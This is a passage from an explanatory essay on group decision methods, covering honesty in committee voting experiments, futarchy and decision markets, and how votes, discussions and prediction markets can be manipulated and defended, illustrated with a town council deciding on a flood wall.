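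Le Quement and Marcin designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They put 384 students at the University of Bonn in committees of three, which chose between a red jar and a blue one by majority vote over 20 rounds. Each student had a known leaning. A "red" student earned 160 points if the committee correctly chose red, 40 if it correctly chose blue, and 10 if it was wrong, and so should want red unless all three clues pointed to blue. In half of the sessions, each student saw only their own clue and could send only one message, "red" or "blue". In the other half, everyone saw all three clues. The researchers removed free conversation and uncertainty about preferences, the two features most likely to have encouraged honesty in the earlier experiment.

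Most students still told the truth, and almost nobody lied about a clue that matched their leaning. The table shows how often they lied when the clue went against their leaning.

| Position of the student | Lied about an unwelcome clue |
|---|---|
| In the minority of a mixed committee | 21.9% |
| In the majority of a mixed committee | 14.9% |
| In a committee with a single leaning | 10.2% |

The minority student's message was usually true, and the other two gave it about as much weight as each other's messages, although in theory it should have been worthless and they should have ignored it. Being in the minority seemed to encourage lying, but less than the top figure suggests, since about 10% of students' reports of unwelcome clues were false even in committees where nobody had anything to gain by lying. The difference between minority and majority students in mixed committees was only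 marginally significant ($p=0.098$).

Concern for the group doesn't explain the honesty well. If students had wanted to maximise total earnings, they would have voted differently in mixed committees than in committees with a single leaning, but when all the clues were public, their votes did not detectably differ. In a separate test, students made the same kind of choice with nobody else's earnings at stake. 70% went with the majority of the clues, and only 27% used the rule that would have earned them the most. It seems that many people tell the truth and follow the majority of the clues because this is the obvious thing to do, and they never work out what they might gain by doing otherwise.

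The averages combine two kinds of student. About 82% consistently told the truth, and they used the most profitable voting rule in only 24% of the cases where they could have. The other 18% consistently lied about unwelcome clues, and they used the profitable rule in about 60% of such cases. Le Quement and Marcin interpret the liars as a sophisticated minority who act on the assumption that everyone else is honest and trusting. They describe this part of their analysis as preliminary, and sorting people by their behaviour after the fact can make the groups look more distinct than they are. If the division is real, it would explain how a mostly honest group can still be exploited.

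If 18% of people are like this, a council of nine picked at random has an 83% chance of including at least one. Suppose one member always claims to have a flood clue and the other eight are honest and trusting. If the council follows the majority of the stated clues, its chance of building a needless wall rises from 10% to 19%. Its overall error rate rises only from 10% to 13%, because the lie also makes the council less likely to miss a real flood. A single liar can therefore shift the decision a good deal towards the option they want, with a smaller effect on accuracy.

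The participants were students playing for about ten euros, and they lied slightly more as the rounds went on. Councillors with large sums at stake and years of practice may lie more often, although they also have reputations to protect.

### Asking for preferences and predictions together

Computer scientists have recently designed ballots that don't rely on either payments or good character. The best-known example comes from Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*. They distinguish people who want an option whatever the facts, people who reject it whatever the facts, and people whose choice depends on the facts, whom they call contingent voters. The ballot has two questions, which for a town deciding whether to repair its old river bank would go roughly as follows:

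1. Do you definitely want the repair, definitely not want it, or does it depend? If it depends, has what you have seen made you more or less inclined to support it than before?
2. If it depends, what percentage of voters do you think will either definitely want the repair or be more inclined to support it?

If more than half of the voters definitely want the repair, or more than half definitely don't, the town does what they want. Otherwise, the organiser calculates the share of voters who definitely want the repair or have become more inclined towards it. The town repairs the bank if this share is higher than the median prediction. When calculating the median, the organiser enters 0% for each definite supporter and 100% for each definite opponent.

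The method adapts the "surprisingly popular" answer to voters who care about the result. Suppose a quarter of the town always wants the repair, a quarter never does, and half want it only if the bank is unsound. Among these contingent voters, 40% will have seen damp patches if the bank is unsound, and 10% if it is sound. They all know these figures and initially think there is a 50% chance that the bank is unsound.

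| | Bank unsound | Bank sound |
|---|---|---|
| Definite supporters | 25% | 25% |
| Contingent voters who saw damp | 20% | 5% |
| Total for comparison | 45% | 30% |
| Median prediction | 36% | 36% |
| Result | repair | no repair |

In an ordinary vote, the contingent voters who saw nothing would oppose the repair. The repair would get 45% of the votes and fail even if the bank was unsound, although 75% of the town would want it if they knew about the danger. The new ballot gives the right result in both cases. The question about becoming "more inclined" matters because a voter whose estimate of the danger rises from 10% to 30% may still oppose the repair, and an ordinary ballot would not record that change.

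Groups of voters also can't gain much by coordinating their lies. Definite supporters would like to raise the count in favour and lower the median prediction, but the organiser already counts them in favour and enters their predictions as 0%, so lying could only hurt them. The same holds in reverse for definite opponents. Contingent voters already get what they want, except for a small chance of error that shrinks exponentially as the electorate grows. In a large electorate, no joint plan can make both definite supporters and definite opponents better off.

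The voters must know how many people are of each type, which is a reasonable assumption in a university department but less so in a town. Schoenebeck and Tao prove that the same guarantees don't hold without this assumption. They also exclude people like Smith, since their contingent voters may differ in how much they care but all shift in the same direction when the facts change.

Deng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, take up Smith's case. Their example is a vote on a housing tax that may raise or lower rents. Landlords want the tax if it will raise rents, and tenants want it if it will lower them. Each side may coordinate its votes. Suppose landlords are a share $\alpha$ of a large electorate, and each has a clue that is right 70% of the time. If they vote according to their clues, the choice that is best for landlords gets about $0.7\alpha$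 of all the votes from landlords alone. The tenants don't know which choice that is either, but if they all vote the same way, they may happen to vote against it. The landlords are safe from defeat in that case only if $0.7\alpha$ is more than one half, so they must make up more than about 71% of the electorate.

Below that level, an ordinary majority vote has no equilibrium that can withstand coalitions. If the tenants all vote for the tax, the landlords vote for it less often to compensate, and then the tenants do better by all voting against it, and so on. Deng and colleagues propose a ballot that asks voters for their type, their clue, and an estimate of how common a clue must be to show which state is the true one. It works whenever the majority's share is above

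$$\frac{1}{1+\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between how often a clue appears in one state and how often it appears in the other. When clues are right 70% of the time in both states, $\Delta$ is 0.4 and the threshold is again 71%, so the new ballot has no advantage over an ordinary vote. It helps when clues are lopsided. If one clue appears 75% of the time in one state and 50% in the other, the threshold falls from 83% to 80%. Under mild assumptions, no ballot that treats voters alike can do better.

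These successes are consistent with Meirowitz's impossibility result. Meirowitz required the right choice every time in a group of any size, whereas Deng and colleagues require it almost every time in a very large group, where a single voter's lie hardly ever matters. Meirowitz's payments shrink in large groups for the same reason. Such results are therefore much less reassuring for a council of nine than for a city.

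The 71% threshold also assumes that a minority of any size can coordinate. In *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations*, Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025) limit how many voters can coordinate and calculate the largest coalition that majority voting can withstand for each size of majority. That maximum stays above zero even when the majority is barely more than half, and it is higher when voters have better information. Tenants who make up 45% of a city could prevent a stable result if they all belonged to one disciplined union, but perhaps not if they could coordinate only within their own buildings.

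## Can a group vote on goals and forecast the consequences?

A group can handle preferences and predictions separately instead of combining them on one ballot. Its members vote on what they want, forecasters estimate how much of it each option would bring, and the group chooses the option forecast to bring the most.

In *Futarchy*, Hanson (2000) proposed a system of government in which elected representatives would define and track a measure of national welfare, while speculators would bet on which policies would raise it. Hanson said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy combines people's values with their information and does a pretty bad job with the information. Futarchy would therefore keep voting for values and use betting markets for information.

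### Futarchy and the flood wall

For the council, futarchy would go roughly as follows:

1. The council votes on a measure. Suppose it picks the total cost of flood damage and flood defences to the town over the next twenty years.
2. It opens one market for each option. A contract in either market pays £1 for every £1m of cost.
3. On a date announced in advance, it compares the prices. If "wall" contracts sell for £2.75 and "no wall" contracts for £3.50, traders expect the wall to save £750,000, so the council builds it.
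4. It cancels every trade in the "no wall" market and returns the money, because nobody will ever see what would have happened without a wall. Twenty years later, it pays the holders of "wall" contracts.

This would prevent the mistake Ann and Bob made when they both voted for a relief channel because they held opposite beliefs about the river. If the measure were their combined gain, the channel would score −5 whichever of them was right, and the council would reject it.

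If traders had to wait twenty years to be paid, few would bother to correct a wrong price unless the council paid interest on their stakes. At 4% interest, a guaranteed £1 in twenty years is worth only 46p today. A measure that gives results within months avoids this problem, but may leave out most of what the council cares about.

### Prices and causes

The price of a "wall" contract reflects how things will go if the council builds the wall, which can differ from what the wall will cause. Similarly, people with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Trials suggest that taking the vitamin might reduce the risk a little.

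Suppose the river is either dangerous, with a 60% chance of a flood in the next twenty years, or calm, with a 10% chance. Traders think the two are equally likely. A flood would do £10m of damage, and the wall costs £1m and halves the chance of a flood. The council has an engineer's confidential report on which kind of river it is. Traders think there is a 90% chance that the council will build the wall if the river is dangerous and a 10% chance if it is calm.

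| | Expected cost with the wall | Expected cost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous river | £4.00m | £6.00m |
| Calm river | £1.50m | £1.00m |
| Average of the two | £2.75m | £3.50m |
| What the market prices imply | £3.75m | £1.50m |

Building the wall would save £750,000 on average, given only what the traders know. But "wall" contracts count only if the council builds the wall, and when it does, the river is dangerous nine times out of ten. The prices therefore make the wall look £2.25m more expensive than doing nothing, so a council that relied on them would choose the wrong option.

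*Prediction Markets are Confounded* raised this problem in 2015, and Hanson had already discussed it in a 1999 talk. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson argues that the problem arises only when the decision rests on information that the prices don't reflect, and he suggests several remedies.

The council could publish the engineer's report or let people who have read it trade. Prices would then match one of the first two rows of the table, and the council would build only if the river was dangerous, at an average cost of £2.5m. It could also promise to decide by price alone. If nobody who had read the report traded, prices would be £2.75 and £3.50, which rank the options correctly, and the council would build without using the information in the report.

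Randomly rejecting some proposals can also help. Hanson suggests doing this to about 5% of the proposals that a group would otherwise accept. A commenter asked whether the market would then need to be conditional on the random rejection, and in the council's case it would. If the council counts random rejections with its other decisions not to build, the "no wall" price rises only from £1.50 to £1.69. A separate market on random rejections would give a price of £5.50, because the river is usually dangerous when the council wants a wall. Comparing £5.50 with £3.75 correctly favours building.

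Another approach is to forecast each combination of circumstances separately, as in the first two rows of the table. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, too many for human traders. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, suggests that AI forecasters could forecast them all, though no studies yet show how well this works.

### Dynomight and Hanson

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that promising to follow the price doesn't solve the problem. An organiser might run a market on each of two coins, promising to flip the coin whose contracts have the higher price, pay £1 per contract if it lands heads, and cancel the other market. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails.

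Buying coin B is almost free of risk if traders expect to learn before the market closes whether it always lands heads or always lands tails. If it is heads, they collect £1. If it is tails, the price of coin B collapses, the organiser flips coin A instead, and they get their money back. They should therefore pay more for coin B, although coin A is slightly more likely to land heads.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, set up this market and revealed the truth about coin B a day before the market closed. According to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders pushed coin B up to about 90%.

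By the time this market closed, though, traders knew the truth about coin B, and prices reflected it. Choosing a coin by the closing price would produce heads about 84% of the time, compared with 60% for always flipping coin A.

Dynomight therefore described a second version, in which the prices can still be wrong at the close. Each day, the market is as likely to close as the organiser is to reveal coin B's nature, so half the time the market closes before anyone learns the truth. Before the reveal, traders value coin B at about 74p, so if the market closes then, the organiser flips it even though it is the worse coin. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but coin B would still be priced above coin A if its chance of being the always-heads coin were just 43%.

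In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepted that both versions distort prices. He pointed out that in both, new information arrives after traders set a price but before the organiser decides, and he advised avoiding that sequence. A group that doesn't know when it will decide can hold a new market just before each possible decision date, with "wait" as an extra option.

Dynomight also proved that if low prices lead to cancelled bets, no change to the payouts can make traders always bid what they believe. Two traders who disagree only about what would happen in the cancelled cases will bid the same amount, because they get their money back in those cases and so expect the same return from every bet.

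Both sides accept that prices can mislead, and they differ mainly over how easily a group can prevent it. The town council can publish its engineer's report and set a date, so Hanson's remedies seem practical there. They would be much harder to apply in a defence ministry that can't publish its intelligence. Even Dynomight wants more of these markets, as long as people treat them like observational statistics. Hanson (2013) comes close to this view in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, arguing that anyone who recommends policies because regressions suggest they will raise GDP should be willing to endorse similar advice from a market.

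### Steering the choice

Forecasters may also lie to influence which option the group picks. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first formalised this problem in 2010. They showed that if a group always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honesty the best strategy for every forecaster in a decision market, even for someone who forecasts only once.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager choosing between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert thinks the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert honestly raises A to 70%, the manager still hires B, cancels the market on A, and pays the expert nothing. But if the expert also pushes B below 70%, the manager hires A. The expert then gets paid for improving A's forecast and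 loses nothing by lying about B, because the manager cancels that market.

With Hanson's market maker and the $b$ of 250 that the Good Judgment Project used, the expert would gain only £5.40 on average by lowering the market's estimate of the project's chance of finishing on time from 80% to 70%.

Chen and colleagues' repair is to choose at random, giving every option some chance, and to divide each score by the chance of the option that the group ends up choosing. If $d_a$ is the chance of option $a$, and $E_a$ is the score that a forecaster expects if the group picks it, the expected payment is

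$$\sum_a d_a\times\frac{1}{d_a}E_a=\sum_a E_a.$$

The chances cancel out, so forecasters gain nothing by changing them. If developer A has a 5% chance of getting the job, the expert's honest correction is worth £108 if A gets it, which is still £5.40 on average. Chen and colleagues also prove that honesty can't be made strictly best if any option has no chance of being chosen, because a forecaster could then say anything about that option without affecting their pay.

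The repair is expensive. If the wall would save £750,000 on average, a 5% chance of not building it costs the town £37,500 on average. Making that chance smaller increases the possible payments to forecasters. The £173 limit on the council's loss from an ordinary market with $b=250$ rises to £3,466 for an option with a 5% chance, and to £17,329 for one with a 1% chance. Traders' possible losses grow in the same way. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that would pass the organiser's risk to a third party, but it wouldn't help the town if the draw decided against building the wall.

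The group also has to carry out the bad option when chance selects it. Chen and colleagues admit that this is "simply not credible behavior" for a manager who wants the faster developer. Voters would probably not re-elect councillors who left homes unprotected because of a lottery.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) avoids the lottery by scoring forecasters on something other than the outcome. The council could commission a second survey of the river, keep it sealed, and ask forecasters to predict its result. If the survey is right 70% of the time, someone who thinks a flood is 93% likely should give a 67% chance that the survey predicts one. The council can convert that answer back into 93%, open the survey, and always choose the best option. Forecasters' pay doesn't depend on the choice, so they have no reason to steer it.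 But the survey's errors must be independent of the forecasters' errors, and its contents must not leak. Like other payments based on someone else's signal, this gives people only a weak reason to be accurate.

### Decision markets in use

Most groups that govern themselves by decision market are DAOs, or decentralised autonomous organisations, which hold money in common and make decisions through software on a blockchain. The best known is MetaDAO. Blockworks' *Futarchy needs ‘one great success’ to become Solana’s go-to governance model* explains that MetaDAO opens a "pass" market and a "fail" market for each proposal, in which people bet on how the decision will affect the price of the organisation's token. Token holders mostly want that price to rise, and it responds within days, so they avoid two of the council's main difficulties.

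By October 2026, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*. That is an average of about $2.3 million each. MetaDAO earned its first operating income in the last quarter of 2025, with $2.51 million in fees, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. These figures show how popular the method is but don't measure the quality of its decisions. People still have a role outside the markets. A MetaDAO filing describes a group of six keyholders, any three of whom can use the group's override powers, and *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that human reviewers must screen proposals.

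In a 2025 trial by Optimism, which supports a family of blockchain networks, forecasters in a three-week contest picked projects to receive grants, while Optimism's Grants Council made its own selection. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* compared three-month growth in the total value of users' deposits in each set of projects. Deposits grew more in the forecasters' picks, but Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* attributes the difference to one outlier, Balancer & Beets, which the Grants Council had narrowly rejected.

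The forecasters risked no real money, and their estimates were far too high. A commenter on *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* calculated that they had predicted growth of about $239 million, while actual growth was about $31 million. The error matters less than its size suggests, because Optimism only had to rank the projects. A more serious weakness is that the trial rewarded forecasters for finding projects that would grow, even if those projects would have grown just as much without a grant. Optimism treats the effect of the grants as a separate question.

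### Central banks

A much older way to separate goals from forecasts doesn't use a market. Congress has told the US Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Before the Fed's policy committee meets, staff economists forecast the economy, including what would happen under alternative policies. The members discuss the forecasts and vote on policy.

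Staff can try to answer the causal question directly by using their model to predict what happens if the committee raises rates and everything else stays the same. Traders betting on inflation after a rate rise would also have to consider what the rise revealed about the committee's private worries. But nobody can check the staff's forecasts for policies the committee rejects, so the committee has to judge the model by the reasoning behind it and its record on the policies the committee chose.

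### Choosing the measure

Congress also left much undecided when it set these goals. It never defined "stable prices", and in 2012 the committee defined them as 2% inflation. When lower inflation would mean fewer jobs, the committee must also decide how to weigh one against the other. These are partly decisions about values, although the committee's members are chosen for their expertise.

The council would face the same difficulty, because its decision could depend on how it measures damage even if everyone agreed on the forecasts. On the traders' average figures, the wall lowers the chance of a flood from 35% to 17.5%, so at a cost of £1m it is worthwhile only if a flood would do more than about £5.7m of damage. The council wouldn't build the wall if it counted only damage to buildings, which might come to £5m, but it would if it also counted lost trade and the cost of rehousing people,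 which might bring the total to £10m.

Members who know the forecasts can work this out, so they may vote for whichever measure favours the option they already want. The council could choose the measure before anyone sees a forecast, but the member on the hill could tell without a forecast that counting lost trade favours the wall. Voting on three or more measures can also produce the same cycles as voting on three or more options. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that in a DAO a handful of people may set a market's terms, and the values built into them, even if the members approve the market in a routine vote.

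Optimism's trial led to such a dispute. In *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, a participant argued that deposits were a poor measure of a grant's success. Some projects, including Beets, counted as wins for the forecasters even though the Grants Council had given them low scores for using their grants inefficiently.

Some philosophers doubt that facts can be separated from values even in the forecasts. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists must make value judgements, because how strong the evidence for a claim needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. An engineer who certifies that the old bank is safe has made such a judgement. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. This is a good defence of forecasting, since an engineer who says that the bank has a 35% chance of failing leaves the council to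 decide what is safe enough.

But Jeffrey's reply doesn't settle which probabilities to ask for. Suppose the wall would push floodwater onto farms downstream, but the council's measure covers only the town. Traders then have no reason to forecast the damage to the farms. The council may learn about it only when a farmer objects, so it needs some way to revise the measure after hearing what the options would do. Revising it gives members another chance to argue for the measure that suits them, but at least they can argue openly about whether to count the farms.

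## How easily can each method be manipulated?

Suppose one of the nine council members owns the building firm that would get the contract for the flood wall, and would make £50,000 from it. The builder wants the wall whether or not a flood is coming. In this case no flood is coming, and the other eight members are honest and suspect nothing. The council's method of deciding determines what the builder can achieve and at what cost.

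### One vote or one forecast

In a secret ballot, the builder can manipulate the result only by voting for the wall. That vote decides the result when the other eight split 4–4, about 14% of the time. Like the liar who always claimed to have a flood clue, the builder raises the chance of a needless wall from 10% to 19%. The builder gives up nothing by doing this, and nobody can detect it.

If the council averages nine forecasts, the builder can move the result further by exaggerating. Suppose the council will build if the average is above 40%, and honest reports would average 37%. The builder believes 60% but reports 100%, which raises the average by 40/9, or 4.4 points, to 41.4%, and the council builds. If the council pays members £100 times the improvement in their Brier score, the lie costs the builder £16 on average, which is little deterrent to someone with £50,000 at stake.

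The median is much harder to move, as it was when the members chose the height of the wall. Even a builder below the median could raise it only as far as the next member's report. The logarithmic pool is easier to move, because it gives extreme reports a lot of influence. Even if the council caps reports at 99% and the other eight all say 50%, the builder can raise the pool to 62%.

Weighting members by their track records limits newcomers' influence, but it makes the best forecaster worth corrupting. The Good Judgment Project's ordinary teams gave their best forecaster about 16 times the weight of the median one. If the builder had 16 times the weight of each of the other eight members, the same lie would move the average by 27 points instead of 4.4.

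### Ranking and ordering the options

Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that with three or more options, the builder may also gain by submitting a false ranking. Many ordinary voters do something similar. *On the Extent of Strategic Voting* (Spenkuch, 2013) uses the incentives in Germany's electoral system to estimate that about 35% of voters abandon their favourite candidate when she is out of contention. Most of them still vote for the contender they like better, so they are hardly attackers, but people designing a voting rule can't assume that ballots will be sincere.

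A builder who chairs the meeting can do more by choosing the order of the votes. In the council's earlier cycle, the wall beat buy-outs, buy-outs beat doing nothing, and doing nothing beat the wall, each by six to three. If the chair puts buy-outs against doing nothing first, buy-outs win that vote and then lose to the wall.

The three members who rank the wall last can defeat this plan by voting strategically, if they anticipate it. They prefer buy-outs to doing nothing, but if they vote for doing nothing in the first round, it wins and then beats the wall. If there is no cycle because one option beats each of the others, that option wins a series of sincere pairwise votes in any order. To prevent this, the chair would have to keep it off the agenda or ask a different kind of question.

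Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a large American flying club and helped to plan the meeting where it would choose its fleet of aircraft. They designed the agenda to lead to the fleet they wanted, and the club chose that fleet. They then studied agendas in laboratory committees. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) concluded that within some range of circumstances a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, though they didn't yet know how wide that range was.

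### Selective disclosure

In a discussion, the builder can influence other people's votes as well as cast one. If the members speak in turn and the builder goes first, one false alarm from the second speaker is enough to start a cascade in favour of the wall. The chance of a needless wall is then 42%, compared with 16% if the builder speaks honestly.

The builder can also mislead colleagues without lying, by leaving out evidence. Suppose the builder has looked through ten independent records, each right 70% of the time. If no flood is coming, about three will wrongly point to a flood and seven won't. The builder reads out only the three that do. Colleagues who started at 50% and take the three at face value will put the chance of a flood at 93%. If they heard all ten, they would put it at 3%.

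In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why withholding evidence can fail. If the colleagues know that the builder has ten records and can't forge any, they should assume that the seven missing ones are reassuring, because otherwise the builder would have shown them. They can't infer this without knowing how many records there are, so a council should ask members what they searched as well as what they found, and have somebody without a stake repeat the search.

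If nobody can check the claims, the builder can invent three clues. The builder mainly risks their reputation, and even that risk is small when the evidence is about a rare event, because someone who warned of a flood that never came can say that the town was lucky.

### The cost of moving a price

A market makes the builder pay for influence. Under Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, a trader who moves the price from $p$ to $q$ makes a profit of $b\ln(q/p)$ if the flood comes and $b\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$ if it doesn't. If $p$ was the right probability, the trader's expected loss is

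$$b\left[p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right].$$

The part in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from $p$, a standard measure of how poorly one probability approximates another. It is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise.

Suppose $b$ is 100 and the builder wants to raise the price from 50p, which is correct, to 80p. The builder must buy about 139 "yes" contracts for £91.63. If the flood comes, the contracts pay about £139 and the builder gains £47. If it doesn't, the builder loses the £91.63. On average, the builder loses £22.31.

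Anyone who knows that 50p is right can collect that £22.31, on average, by trading the price back down. The builder then has to pay again to push it back up, so doing this ten times costs £223. An attack also makes it more profitable to study the river. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) shows in a theoretical model that manipulation can make prices more accurate for this reason when traders are unsure which price the manipulator wants.

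Small pushes are very cheap, however. Raising a correct price from 50p to 55p costs £0.50 on average. If the correct price is 30p and the council will build if the price is above 40p, the builder can push it to 41p at an expected cost of £2.60. In a decision market it may cost even less, because the organiser cancels the trades on the rejected option. The council can't rely on this cost to stop someone with £50,000 at stake, so it needs other traders to notice the false price, have the money to correct it, and be confident that the builder doesn't know something they don't.

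### Attacks on real and laboratory markets

In two early experiments, traders tried to manipulate prediction markets and failed. Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran laboratory markets in 2006 in which some traders earned a bonus for higher prices. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) reports that the other traders knew the direction of the bias and allowed for it, so the manipulation had no effect. A later experiment by Oprea and colleagues added observers who used the prices to make predictions, and the manipulators failed to mislead them.

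Those manipulators still had to bear their trading losses, but Deck and colleagues removed that restraint. Each of their manipulators knew the truth, held a third of the cash in the market, and earned money only when people watching the prices invested in the wrong outcome. In two sessions without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the price justified by all the traders' information was 0.69 and 0.59. In the session with manipulators, it was 0.02. Three sessions are weak evidence, and Deck and colleagues deliberately favoured the manipulators. But the builder's position is similar, because a £50,000 contract makes trading losses irrelevant. The unfilled offers to buy and sell stayed informative, so a council whose market is being manipulated might learn more from those offers than from the last price.

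History has mostly been kinder to markets. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, examined attacks on three election markets:

- On the TradeSports exchange in October 2004, one trader's sales cut the price of George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 within minutes. By three minutes after the attack ended, its effect was no longer statistically detectable.
- In New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944, newspapers often accused party operatives of betting to make their candidates look stronger. Prices returned to near their earlier level within days.
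- In the Iowa Electronic Markets in 2000, Rhode and Strumpf made random investments themselves, worth about 2% of all trading. Prices typically recovered within a few hours.

The TradeSports trader may still have got what they wanted, because the attack received wide press coverage. It cost about $20,000, while a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* cost $200,000 at the time.

The largest experiment, *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025), is less reassuring. It randomly assigned 817 markets on the forecasting site Manifold to a bet that raised the price by 5 points, a bet that lowered it by 5 points, or no bet. The bets created a 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets.

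| Time after the bets | Remaining gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

Manifold's users were trading for charity donations and status, so Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test in 110 markets that paid out in something close to dollars. Their trades cost $15.72 on average and moved prices by 4 points. The gap narrowed somewhat faster than in the earlier test, though the sample was too small to be sure of that, and some of it remained six days later.

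These results conflict with Rhode and Strumpf's less than they seem to. A 44-point fall in a presidential market with no news is obviously suspicious, and traders can make thousands of dollars by correcting it. A 5-point rise in a quiet market looks like somebody's honest opinion, and other traders may partly adopt it. Busier markets did recover better. After a week, prices had moved 33% of the way back in markets with at least the median number of traders, and 17% in the rest. Markets also seemed to recover better when the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question, which gave traders another forecast to compare with the price.

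A council's own market would be much more like the quiet markets. The council has nine members, while Rasooly and Rozzi's markets had 27 traders on average. In their simulation of a market with eleven traders, only about 40% of the shock ever disappeared.

An opponent of the wall might get the council to ignore an accurate price without trading, just by spreading a rumour that the builder has been buying. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021, *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*), managers made too little use of prices when manipulators were present, and suspicion of manipulation alone led them to choose worse policies.

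### Bought votes and invented members

So far the builder has kept to the rules, but voting is much less safe if the builder breaks them. If the builder secretly controls a second vote, the chance of a needless wall rises from 19% to 35%. It rises to 58% with three votes in total and 83% with four, and with five the wall is certain.

Those votes may cost very little if the council votes openly. In 2007 the economist Ernesto Dal Bó showed how a briber can take advantage of a single vote rarely being decisive. The builder promises each colleague a large sum if their vote for the wall turns out to be decisive, and £1 if it doesn't. Each colleague then does better by voting for the wall, whatever the others do. They all vote for it, so no single vote is decisive and the builder pays £8 in total. A secret ballot prevents this, because the builder can't see who has earned the money.

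In an online vote, the builder might invent voters instead of buying them. This badly undermines the methods that measure how strongly people feel. Under quadratic voting, splitting ten votes among ten accounts cuts their total cost from 100 to 10. The pivotal tax is even more vulnerable, because two members who exaggerate together can get the wall without paying any tax, and the builder can do the same alone by inventing two members.

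This trick doesn't work on Hanson's market maker. The cost of moving the price depends only on the total number of contracts, so a trader pays the same with ten accounts as with one.

### Insider trading and causing the event

*Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two problems with prediction markets. A trader may use confidential information, or may be able to influence the event being predicted.

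Trading on confidential information makes prices more accurate, and one remedy for misleading decision markets was to let people who had read the engineer's report trade. But such trading takes money from everyone else, who may then stop trading, and it rewards people for betraying whoever trusted them. Levin and colleagues explain that under US commodities law, it is normally illegal only if the trader obtained or used the information deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. Some trading platforms have stricter rules.

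Several cases of suspected insider betting came to light in 2026. Prosecutors charged a soldier who allegedly bet $33,000 on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and ended up with over $400,000 (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). An employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faced charges over bets on the firm's audit clients (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*). In October, Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary (Scripps News, 2026, *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary*). Small bets are a problem for investigators because it is hard to tell a lucky guess from a bet based on inside information.

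Influence over the event is worse, since it can change what happens as well as who profits. In October 2025, people had bet about $84,000 on what Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, would say in a call with investors. Its head, Brian Armstrong, ended the call by reading out a list of the words they had bet on. There was no sign that Armstrong had a bet, but he showed how easily one speaker can settle such a market. A councillor who holds contracts on whether the town will build a wall has the same power and a financial reason to use it. A market on whether the river will flood is much safer, because nobody on the council can cause a flood.

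### Disputes over the answer

Somebody also has to decide whether the event happened. Polymarket refers disputes to the holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, who vote with their tokens. In March 2025, one of its markets paid out as if Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries hadn't yet signed one. Press reports said that one holder had used three accounts to cast about a quarter of the votes. That summer, traders who had bet more than $200 million argued over whether Volodymyr Zelensky had worn a suit. Many news outlets said he had, but the token holders decided he hadn't.

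So a market can depend on a vote in which people can buy as many votes as they can afford. The council can reduce the risk by choosing a question that leaves little to argue about, such as whether the river will pass 4 metres at a named gauge, and by appointing in advance a judge who has no bet and no stake in the wall.

| Method | Builder's best attack | Cost to the builder | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
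| Majority vote | Vote for the wall regardless, or buy more votes | Nothing for one vote; £8 for all the rest if voting is open | Secret ballot, checks on identity |
| Series of pairwise votes | Choose the order | Nothing, for a chair | Let members set the order, or rank all the options at once |
| Quadratic voting or pivotal tax | Invent members | Little or nothing | Checks on identity |
| Average of forecasts | Report 100% | A worse score, £16 in the example | Use the median |
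| Discussion | Speak first, show only the alarming records | Nothing, unless someone checks | Written first opinions, declared interests, a full list of what each member searched |
| Prediction market | Push the price just past the council's threshold | £2.60 in the example, and more each time someone corrects it | More traders, an outside forecast, a price averaged over weeks |
| Any market | Bet on an event one controls, or sway the judge | The stake and the risk of prosecution | Bans on interested traders, a precise question, an independent judge |

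## How good are AI forecasters, alone and in panels?
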